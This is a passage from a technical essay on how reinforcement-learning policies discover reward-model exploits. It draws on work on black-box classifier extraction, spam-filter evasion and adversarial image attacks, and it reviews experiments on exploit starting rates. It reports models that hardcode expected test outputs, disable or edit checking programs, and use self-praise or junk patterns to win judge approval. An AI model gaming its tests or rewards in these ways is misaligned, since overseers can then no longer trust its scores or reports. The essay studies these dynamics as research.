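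Hiding the probabilities made this harder but didn't prevent it. A yes-or-no answer shows only which side of the boundary a point is on, so the attacker has to search along each feature for the place where the answer changes. Each query can halve the remaining range, so ten queries can narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average with this approach, 50 times as many as with probabilities. They also tried fitting a copy to the answers so far, querying the points where the copy was least certain, and refitting. After 827 queries on average, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs.

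Small neural networks were harder to copy. For one with 2,225 parameters, 2,225 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.7% of test cases, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. Each answer contained five probabilities, whereas a reward model returns one score.

But a model can be easier to copy than its number of parameters suggests. In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model with 412,160 unknown parameters by solving 41,216 equations. That was too few equations to determine the parameters, but the copy's probabilities differed from the original's by only about 0.001.

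### Fooling a classifier without learning it

An attacker rarely needs a full copy of the scoring rule. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies a spammer who can send test messages through a filter and see which ones it blocks. The spammer has an ideal message, and every change makes it less persuasive. The aim is to get a message through while losing as little persuasiveness as possible.

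If the filter is linear and its features are numbers that the spammer can vary freely, the method has four steps:

1. Take one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. Change the features of the blocked message one at a time to match the other, until the filter's answer changes. The feature that changed the answer must have some weight.
2. Adjust that feature by binary search until the message is almost exactly on the boundary, then move it one unit away.
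3. For every other feature, search for the change that brings the message back to the boundary. A feature that has to change by two units has half the weight of the one in step 2.
4. Return to the ideal message and change only the feature with the most weight for its cost, by just enough to get through.

The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features, and the spammer can get as close as they like to the lowest possible cost.

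Word weights are harder to learn because a message either contains a word or doesn't, so the spammer can't search along a range of values. Lowd and Meek prove that even finding out whether a given word ever affects the filter's decision is NP-complete. A word with a tiny weight may change the decision only when the weights of other words add up to exactly the threshold, and finding such a combination is the subset-sum problem.

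The spammer can still find a nearly optimal message without learning which words matter. Starting from any message that gets through, the spammer undoes single changes, or replaces two changes with one, for as long as the result still gets through. When no such step remains, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a message with fewer than half as many changes could get through, at least one of its changes would help more than some pair of the current ones, and the spammer would already have made that replacement. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends the result for numerical features to many curved boundaries, again without requiring the attacker to reconstruct the boundary.

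Lowd and Meek tested the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. When it succeeded, more than half of the messages it found needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and none needed more than 50% extra. But in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the spammer never found a first word that changed the decision. The method also took many queries. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median was 261,000 against one filter and 119,000 against the other.

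Restricting the spammer to the 1,000 most common words cut these medians to 25,000 and 10,000, though the messages needed somewhat more changes. A random list of 1,000 words did about as well, so the reduction came from having fewer words to search, and knowing which words were common added little.

### How much a good prior saves

Attacks on image classifiers show what more informative priors can do. An adversarial example is an image with changes, often too small for a person to notice, that make a classifier mislabel it. An attacker who has the classifier's parameters can calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the classifier's error. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, considered an attacker who can only submit images and see the resulting error L. Such an attacker can estimate the slope in any direction v by taking a small step δ:

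slope along v ≈ [ L(x + δv) − L(x) ] / δ

Measuring every pixel value separately in this way would take 268,204 queries for one gradient of a standard classifier, Inception v3.

The attacker doesn't need the whole gradient. Ilyas and colleagues gave an attack the correct direction of change for a random 20% of pixel values and random directions for the rest, and it still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. Earlier attacks exploited this by measuring the slope in a few random directions. Ilyas and colleagues proved that such attacks are close to the best possible if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance.

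Attackers know in advance that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so they can measure them in blocks. They also know that the gradient changes little from one step of the attack to the next. Ilyas and colleagues built an attack based on a bandit algorithm that carries its gradient estimate forward and corrects it with each new measurement. With a limit of 10,000 queries per image, the failure rate fell from 22.2% with an earlier method to 4.6%. On images where the earlier method also succeeded, the average number of queries fell from 1,735 to 703. In a second setting, which used a different measure of how much the image was changed, it fell from 2,938 to 999.

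Even a poor guess at the gradient helps. The best estimate from q random directions has a squared cosine similarity to the true gradient of q/d on average, where d is the number of pixel values. A guess with cosine similarity α is therefore about as accurate as the best estimate from α²d random directions. For Inception v3, a guess with a similarity of only 0.1 is as accurate as an estimate from about 2,700 random directions.

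Recent attacks get such guesses from surrogate models, which are other classifiers whose gradients the attacker can calculate. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to classifiers that return only a label, and its attack needed fewer queries than 11 earlier methods. One version checks how well each surrogate's gradient fits and weights it accordingly, so a misleading surrogate does less harm.

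*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports a larger saving for another label-only attack. Starting the search from a change designed on a surrogate model reduced the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the images took 12 queries or fewer, so the other half must have averaged more than 4,000.

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) describes an attack that uses a language model's general knowledge as the prior. Given a photograph, the language model suggests ordinary edits, such as a different background, weather or surface material, and an image generator makes them. The language model then receives each edit's effect on the classifier's scores and refines the most successful edit. With at most 100 queries per image, this attack had a higher success rate than four earlier methods against all eight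 classifiers tested, and it used the fewest queries against seven of them. These edits are easy to see, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for attacks that make tiny changes. Edits that worked on one image often worked on others of the same class, so an attacker can reuse them.

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, warn that many attacks described as black-box rely on information about the target, such as its training data or number of classes, and find that this inflates estimates of how well attacks transfer between models. The savings above therefore depend on the attacker having a prior that suits the target.

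### Learning from one yes or no per episode

The attackers so far get an answer about a single input. An agent that takes many steps before it receives any feedback also has to work out which steps mattered. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study an extreme case, in which the agent learns only whether the whole episode succeeded. They assume that

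P(success) = σ( w · φ(τ) )

where τ is everything that happened in the episode, φ(τ) is a list of d known features of it, and w is a list of unknown weights. This is logistic regression again, with noisy labels in place of exact probabilities.

After each episode, the algorithm refits w to all the successes and failures so far. It then chooses the policy that maximizes the predicted chance of success plus a bonus for unfamiliar features and steps, which encourages exploration. Chatterji and colleagues prove that regret over N episodes grows in proportion to √N, up to logarithmic factors, so learning is possible even from such limited feedback. But finding the maximizing policy in each round may take too much computation. A version that avoids this needs further assumptions, and its regret grows as N^(2/3).

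The bound also increases when success is very likely or very unlikely, because each label then provides little information. It contains the square root of a factor κ, which is at least 1/(p(1 − p)) for any success probability p that can occur. This minimum is 4 when p is 50% and about 101 when p is 1%, so its square root is about five times larger at 1%.

Part of the bound comes from learning how the environment responds to each action. That part should disappear for text, where the result of adding a token is known. The remainder still grows faster than d³√N. Regret can't exceed N, so even with ten features the bound is uninformative until the agent has completed more than a million episodes. An algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that a policy could learn a realistic reward model this way.

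Developers can also make the feedback more detailed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a method that divides the score among the tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how much each token contributed to the score.

### When the designer has the limited feedback

Some papers on strategic classification also describe partial or bandit feedback, but it is the designer who receives it. In *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023), a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. The applicants know the bank's rule exactly, because the bank announces it before they respond.

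People change their features to get accepted, and the bank learns only from those it accepts. Applicants who change their features do so only enough to reach the boundary, so anyone strictly beyond it must have reported their real features. The main algorithm of Harris and colleagues learns only from data that is certain to be unaltered. Its regret grows as √T, but with a factor of about (1 − δ)^(−d), where δ is how far people can change their features. With δ = 0.5 and d = 10 features, this factor is about 1,000. Alternatively, the bank can accept everyone for a while, so that nobody has a reason to game the rule, and then use what it has learned. Regret then grows as d · T^(2/3), which is lower when there are few applicants.

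*Online Strategic Classification With Noise and Partial Feedback* (Zhao, Mao and Liang, 2025) likewise assumes that the designer announces its classifier and sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. The paper obtains regret of order √T even when the outcomes are noisy. Neither result shows how an agent could learn a hidden rule, because the agents in both models already know the rule.

### Where the comparison with a policy fails

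Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, write that an agent's efficiency depends on what information it seeks, how it seeks it and what it retains. A policy trained by a standard policy gradient samples responses according to their current probabilities, with no bonus for those whose scores would be most informative, so what it learns depends heavily on the starting policy.

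A policy also doesn't design its attempts as Lowd and Meek's spammer does, by changing one feature and holding the others fixed. This matters less when scores are graded, since Tramèr and colleagues used them to recover linear rules from random queries. But their queries covered the whole range of possible inputs. A policy's responses to a prompt resemble one another, and usually become more alike as training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

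The image attack that measures slopes in random directions is the closest match to a policy gradient. Both methods try random variations, weight each by its score and move in the average direction. A rough estimate of the gradient is often enough, which helps explain how training can succeed without carefully chosen queries. But the attacker estimates how the score depends on each pixel, which is local information about the classifier. A policy gradient estimates how the average score depends on the policy's own parameters, and doesn't identify which features of a response the reward model favours.

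Those parameters also make the regret bounds hard to apply. The bounds assume either that actions are unrelated or that the agent knows which features connect them. A policy's shared parameters connect its responses, as features do in a linear bandit, but these connections may not match how the reward model scores responses.

Most bandit algorithms keep an estimate of the rule that is separate from their choice of action. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) describes one for language models. The algorithm scores a sample of responses from the starting policy, estimates the reward function from the scores, and calculates the best policy for that estimate. It then samples from the new policy and refits the estimate to all the data. If developers changed the KL penalty, the algorithm could calculate a new policy from its existing estimate, whereas a policy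 gradient method would need more rollouts.

Some policy-gradient methods, including the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, train a second network to predict the policy's average score. That network provides a baseline for the updates, but the policy doesn't use it when writing a response. If a trained policy can predict which responses its reward model will score highly, it must do so with the same parameters it uses to write.

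## Which exploits training finds first

Because a policy-gradient method uses only the scores of sampled responses, the highest-scoring exploit has no effect on training until the policy produces it. In the meantime, training may strengthen a lower-scoring exploit that the policy already produces often. Which exploit training finds first therefore depends on the starting policy as well as on the reward model.

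### How the starting policy limits the search

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, worked out how many scores a policy needs before it reliably gives the right answer. In their model, every response has N tokens from a vocabulary of V, and each prompt has exactly one correct response. That response earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. If the starting policy gives the correct response with probability α, a version of policy gradient can bring the error rate down to ε with roughly

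(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, leaving out logarithmic factors.

The quantity γ comes from an assumption about how learnable the task is. Training changes only the last layer of the model, a list of weights w applied to fixed features φ. Some ideal weights w\* must score the correct next token above every alternative by at least γ, as long as the tokens before it are correct:

w\* · φ(correct next token) ≥ w\* · φ(any other token) + γ

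The formula follows from how the algorithm searches. For each prompt, it first checks an answer from the current policy, which takes one query. If that answer is wrong, it samples from the starting policy until it finds the right one, which takes about 1/α queries. It needs only about 1/γ² such searches before the weights are good enough. With γ = 0.1, training takes on the order of 10,000 queries if the starting policy gives the right answer one time in a hundred, and on the order of 100 million if it does so one time in a million. Ordinary policy gradient, which samples only from the current policy, behaves similarly but learns more slowly.

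The result covers prompts where α isn't negligible. To describe a whole set of prompts, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile:

Q(ε) = the largest α such that at most a fraction ε of prompts have a probability of α or less

Suppose the starting policy gives the correct response at least 1% of the time on 90% of prompts and does no better than random typing on the other 10%. The quantile at ε = 0.2 is at least 1%, so each search takes at most about 100 attempts, and training can reach an error of 20% with fairly few attempts. To get the error below 10%, the policy has to learn some of the prompts on which it is only guessing. For ε below 0.1, the quantile is 1/Vᴺ, so a search can take Vᴺ attempts, which is about a trillion even with only two choices per token and 40 tokens.

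Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no algorithm can avoid this limit in the worst case if it gets feedback only on whether whole responses are correct. Better pretraining isn't an easy way around it either, because in the worst case a model trained on enough labelled examples to lift the quantile well above chance has also been trained on enough to reach the target error without reinforcement learning. In their paper, going beyond the starting policy's support means learning responses whose starting probability is close to chance, not exactly zero.

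Rewards for each step make the search much easier. Suppose the correct response has 20 tokens, and the policy picks each one with probability ½ if the previous ones are right. It writes the whole response about once in a million attempts. If it gets a score after every token, it can retry each token until it is right, which takes about 40 checks. The number of checks now depends on the least likely token. For a response of N tokens from a vocabulary of V, it grows in the worst case with N · V instead of Vᴺ. In a small experiment on artificial data, prompts whose starting probability of a correct response was near zero stayed there under rewards for whole responses but improved under rewards for each token.

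The theorem is about correct answers, so applying it to exploits is an inference. The proof requires only a rewarded response, correct or not. But the theorem assumes only one rewarded response per prompt, while an exploit usually competes with honest answers that also score well. Exploits can also be easier to find than the theorem implies. Many different responses may contain the same exploit, such as a confident tone, and α is then their combined probability. Because a reward model gives graded scores, a response with half of an exploit may also score slightly better, which works like a reward for each step. The barrier should matter most for exploits that earn no reward until they are complete.

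### A race between a common exploit and a rare one

Competition between exploits is easiest to see with a formula that reweights each kind of response by its reward:

weight = starting probability × e^(k × reward)

This is the optimal policy from earlier, under a KL penalty with k = 1/β. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) shows that k can also stand for training time. An idealised policy gradient moves the policy along exactly this path, called exponential tilting, and GRPO stayed very close to it in numerical tests.

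Suppose ordinary answers have a starting probability of 0.91 and a reward of 0.5. A common exploit has a probability of 0.09 and a reward of 0.7, and a rare exploit has a probability of one in a million and a reward of 1. One response type overtakes another when their weights are equal, which happens at

k = log(ratio of starting probabilities) / (difference in rewards)

The common exploit overtakes ordinary answers at k = log(0.91/0.09)/0.2, or about 11.6. The rare exploit overtakes the common one only at k = log(90,000)/0.3, or about 38. The last column of the table shows the rare exploit's share if it had started at one in a thousand.

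| k | Ordinary answers | Common exploit | Rare exploit | Rare exploit, starting at one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 9% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 11.6 | 50% | 50% | 0.02% | 15% |
| 15 | 33% | 66% | 0.07% | 40% |
| 25 | 6% | 92% | 2% | 95% |
| 38 | 0.3% | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |

When β is 0.05, k = 20, and the optimal policy uses the common exploit 84% of the time and the rare one 0.4% of the time. So even a policy that had learned every score would mostly use the lower-scoring exploit.

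Sampling favors the common exploit more than the formula does, because the formula counts the rare exploit's score before the policy has produced that exploit. Ten thousand rollouts from the starting policy have about a 1% chance of containing the rare exploit. If its starting probability were one in a thousand, it would almost certainly appear in those rollouts, about ten times on average, and it would overtake the common exploit at k = 15.

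If the rare exploit does turn up late in training, it could spread quickly. Suppose seven responses in a group of eight use the common exploit and score 0.7, while the eighth uses the rare one and scores 1. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single pass among seven failures.

### Starting rates and the first exploit

In one of the earliest recorded exploits, OpenAI's 2020 policies wrote longer summaries. A policy hardly has to search for this exploit because every batch already contains some long responses.

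More recent experiments measure how often an exploit occurs before training, then record when that rate starts rising quickly. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect asked a small Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word in each run.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half of the stories had it |
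|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

The relationship gets steeper at low rates in these figures, although Prime Intellect describes it as flattening below 1%. The fivefold drop in frequency from "forgotten" to "midnight" added 7 steps, and another fivefold drop to "copper" added 27. We would expect this if learning is delayed until rare words appear. With 128 stories per step, "midnight" initially appeared about twice a step and "Tuesday" about once every five steps. The lowest rates are rough, though. All six percentages are multiples of 1/640, so the rate for "Tuesday" may come from a single story.

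The experiment supports Prime Intellect's conclusion that no exploit is too rare for training to find only for starting rates down to about 0.16%. A run of 100 steps produces 12,800 stories. If an exploit stayed at a starting rate of one in a million, the chance of it appearing in any of those stories would be only about 1.3%.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, let several exploits compete. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with other language models judging whether its answers were correct. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that consists only of "{" or "Thought process:". The researchers measured how often each judge accepted each of 14 such patterns. They then fine-tuned the policy to produce the patterns at different rates. For each pattern they calculated its exposure, which is the number of accepted responses it should earn per training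 step:

exposure = responses per step × starting rate × acceptance rate

Exploits took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs and the highest starting rate in only 2. The time it took was close to proportional to 1/exposure, much like the 1/α in the theorem. The tilting formula gives a delay that depends on the logarithm of the starting probability, so it predicts the order of exploits better than their timing.

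In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, one that the policy produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. In two of the runs, the judge accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%, but the policy produced "{" several times as often. The more common pattern took hold first in all four runs. In three, the more accepted pattern took hold 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had replaced the common one by step 300. In the fourth, the more accepted pattern had disappeared from the policy's responses, so the common one stayed.

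The researchers attribute the takeovers to how GRPO compares responses within a group. Early on, most responses fail, so any pattern the judge accepts becomes more common. Once the first exploit fills most of each group, the group's average reward rises to that exploit's acceptance rate, and only a pattern the judge accepts more often can still become more common.

The same comparison explains why exploits took hold only on hard problems. An exploit and a correct answer earned the same reward, so an exploit gained little on problems that the policy usually solved. An accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. Prime Intellect found that exploits also spread quickly on very easy tasks, but there the secret word earned a bonus on top of the reward for the task. When every response does the task perfectly, their rewards differ only by the bonus. In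 both experiments, the spread of an exploit depended on how much better it scored than the policy's other responses.

The main weakness of Lyu and colleagues' evidence is that they had to plant the patterns. A policy can't learn that an exploit works if it never produces it, even one as easy to write as "{". Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained any of the patterns, and in three comparison runs without planting, no exploit took hold within 300 steps.

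### When the starting rate is not enough

Some policies that hack more at the start of training take much longer to reach the point where at least half of their responses are hacks. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found this in a collection of 325 training runs on programming problems. Runs from the same starting policy also reached that point at widely different times, depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses per problem. Runs with more responses per problem tended to get there earlier, probably because rare hacks turned up sooner.

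These results don't contradict those of Lyu and colleagues, who compared exploits that competed within one run. Those exploits shared the same learning rate and problems, so differences between training recipes couldn't affect their order. Deng and colleagues compared whole runs and counted all hacks together, without adjusting for how reliably each kind earned its reward.

That reliability may explain another of their findings. In one setting, a program could earn full reward by passing the few example tests shown in the prompt. Most responses that passed only these tests were ordinary programs with mistakes. Programs with the expected outputs written into them were much rarer, but they eventually dominated. A program with mistakes passes by luck, so making mistakes more likely won't make the next one pass. Copying the expected outputs works nearly every time, so it earns a much higher reward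 on average than making mistakes does.

Deng and colleagues used these runs to build a simulator that tracks how a reward for hacking one problem changes the policy's behaviour on others. They fitted it to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict when hacking would take over in a larger one. Its predictions of the median time were off by 11% on average, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. They also used it to choose four orderings of the problems, which delayed hacking by 97% on average compared with four standard orderings. Training on easy problems first made hacking happen earlier, perhaps because the policy then ended on the hardest problems, where honest answers rarely succeed.

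How often a policy uses an exploit can also change before the exploit's reward has had much effect. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge one artificial bias at a time, each worth the same bonus. On a dataset of writing instructions, the policy began to exploit a preference for certain words at step 116, one for a certain layout at step 301 and one for self-praise at step 478. Early in training, self-praise was less common in good responses than in bad ones, while the favoured words were about equally common in both. Training for quality was therefore probably making self-praise rarer while the bonus was making it more common. In two of the eight settings, the policy never exploited the bias, which the researchers suspect was because it produced the behaviour too rarely. The pattern is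 based on only six runs.

Exploits can also develop gradually. In a coding experiment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that honest solutions dominated at first. The policy then more often produced solutions that passed the tests used for the reward but only partly satisfied a stricter set, and sustained hacking began only around step 164. These partial solutions may have been a stepping stone to hacking, much as rewards for each step are in the theorem.

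### Whether training goes beyond the starting policy

Researchers disagree about how strictly the starting policy limits what training can find. Most of the evidence comes from training on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The usual measure is pass@256, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256.

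*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) started the dispute by showing that trained models do better than their starting models when each gets one attempt, but worse when each gets tens or hundreds. This suggested that training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, and that it loses some existing ones.

Liu's tilting model shows how the loss can happen. Suppose one strategy solves 80% of problems and another solves the remaining 20%, and the starting policy uses each half of the time. It solves half of the problems on one attempt and practically all of them in 256. Training that moves 99% of the weight to the first strategy raises the single-attempt rate to 79% but lowers pass@256 to about 98.5%. Liu proves that when each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy solves, any gain in the single-attempt rate makes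 some problem harder to solve. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen what a policy can solve without a tradeoff, but the tilting model only moves weight between strategies the policy already has, so it excludes the discovery of new ones by assumption.

Evidence from released models also suggests that training adds little ability to solve new problems. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or getting answers right more consistently. Problems that the starting model had missed in all eight attempts but the trained model solved added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. The paper also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up on closer inspection.

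By contrast, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a policy can learn to solve new problems even while its pass@256 falls. If even one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve it within 256, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256 but can still make the policy less varied. In the paper's experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised the single-attempt rate from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yet early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times. When training used only problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult tests. This was possible because wrong answers earned −1, so training could make them less likely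 without a correct answer to reinforce.

The training method also matters. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) trained a model on a planned sequence of problems, and the model solved some that it had missed 256 times before training. Standard training did slightly worse than the starting model on average. *Ring-Zero* (2026) found that, in a trillion-parameter model, the share of problems solved in 1,024 attempts rose early and then levelled off, while the single-attempt rate kept rising. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) studied models that use a search tool. On one type of question, training added five solvable problems and lost one, but these are too few changes to conclude much.

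These findings conflict less than they seem to, because 256 failures don't show that a solution is out of reach. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If training later makes that solution common, researchers can describe it either as a new ability or as one the model already had. The theorem allows for both descriptions, since under it a solution becomes harder to learn as its starting probability shrinks. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly suggests that training is most likely to unlock new behaviour near the edge of what the starting model can do.

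Models are capable of many exploits that they have no tendency to try. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the program that checked their answers. A model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by editing the files so that any answer passed. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. Two of these models went on to cheat in 80–90% of their responses at the peak of training, but another, Llama-3.1-8B, still never learned to. In a separate test on three small models with 2,000 examples each, cheating rose sharply later in training when 5% of the examples contained cheating than when 10% or 20% did.

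The starting policy may also influence which exploit a model settles on. A 7-billion-parameter model that had seen the cheating examples disabled the checking program. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat without them changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. Both tricks earned the full reward, so the reward didn't favor either one. The models also differed in size, so Khalifa and colleagues can't attribute the difference to the examples alone. A model may also start out more likely to use an exploit because it has read documents that describe it.

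## What pretraining tells a policy about how it will be scored

Pretraining can prepare a policy for its reward model even without documents that describe an exploit. The policy may have picked up habits that happen to score well, such as showing calculations step by step. It may know facts about grading, for instance that programs often check only the final number in an answer to a mathematics problem. It may also expect language models to behave in certain ways, because its training text describes chatbots that flatter users or cheat on tests. All three affect what the policy does before it receives any score. They would all go into the prior mean in the formula that combines a prior with a signal, but only the facts about grading are knowledge of the scoring rule.

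### Rewards that carry no information

The clearest evidence about habits comes from experiments whose rewards couldn't teach the policy anything about correct answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained largely on mathematics, under several reward rules, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Before this training, the model scored 49.4%.

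| Which responses earned the reward | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those with the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those with a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all responses, at random | 21.4 |
| Those that put any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It got 61% of these answers right, compared with 28% of those in ordinary language. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 96%. If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, which accounts for nearly half of the gain. Making the original model begin every answer by saying it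 would use Python raised accuracy to 64.4%.

Writing code helped only models that were good at it. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family, wrote code in 92% of its answers but was more accurate when it didn't, and the same opening sentence lowered its accuracy by 19 points. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct never wrote code unprompted, and its accuracy fell by 22 points when it was made to. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers barely improved the Llama and OLMo2 models, and sometimes made them worse.

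Some of the gain may not reflect better reasoning. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the standard chat format lowers the Qwen model's accuracy before training. Much of the model's apparent improvement only recovered the accuracy it already had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that a model trained this way should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt.

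### Why random rewards can help

A random reward favours no response over any other, so on average its advantages should cancel out. Shao and colleagues suggested that they don't quite cancel because of clipping, which is the part of GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.8 can rise to 0.96, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Unlikely tokens also reach the limit sooner, so clipping could favour what the policy already tends to write. When they turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, though some runs still improved by chance.

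Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result. The same Qwen model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping made. They proposed that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. If n of the G responses in a group are correct, the advantage that correct responses lose on average, compared with accurate rewards, is

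n(G − n) / G

In a group of 16 responses, the formula gives 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if either 14 or 2 are correct. It measures what a policy loses by not getting accurate rewards, so by itself it can't explain why accuracy rises.

Wu and colleagues blamed contamination: the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, and it answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. The Qwen model completed none of the problems in a newer set. When the researchers trained it on randomly generated arithmetic that it couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards steadily improved its performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve memorised answers.

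Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards have since worked on newly generated problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2. One came from the end of ordinary pretraining, and the other had trained on a further 5 billion tokens of selected text, including task-focused material. On grade-school arithmetic, the earlier version started at 2.5% and the later one at 13.5%. The researchers trained both versions on stored responses from each, with the same random rewards, and repeated each combination 16 times. Training on the earlier version's responses raised the earlier version's score by an average of 0.6 points and the later version's by 4.5. Training on the later version's responses raised them by 2.9 and 13.7. In each comparison the two versions received identical responses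 and rewards, so the difference in gains must have come from what each had learned before.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Picking the best run requires the correct answers, so the averages are a fairer measure. Across twelve versions from the later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

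*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the exact mechanism as an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Whatever the mechanism, a random reward contains no information about which answers are correct, so any skill the policy gains must come from its earlier training or its prompts.

How much of a result comes from the reward therefore depends on the starting policy. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards produced 74% of the gain that correct ones did. For OLMo-2 at the end of ordinary pretraining, the average gain was 4.3 points with random rewards and 79.5 with correct ones, or about 5% as much. If a policy becomes more confident while training against a reward model that favours confidence, this may look like an exploit even if the scores did not cause it. Developers could check by repeating the run with the same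 scores assigned to responses at random.

### Guessing a rule without seeing it

A model with factual knowledge of scoring should be able to say what would raise a score before it receives one. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, tested this by having language models advise simulated people in five settings, with 1,000 people in each. The models saw a person's features but not the scoring rule, which was a simple classifier trained on real records. They had to divide effort among the features, judging whether the likely benefit was worth the effort. The researchers compared the models' advice with a theoretical best response calculated from the rule.

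The table gives the average increase in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Best response to the known rule | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| High income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

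A language model can beat the best response here because the best response is calculated with a penalty for effort and an approximation of the rule. In two settings, good advice was easy to give. The law school rule had only two features that people could change, undergraduate grades and admission test scores, and raising either one helps. Public assistance was a better test, because a person qualifies by having less income. All three models put most of their effort into lowering income.

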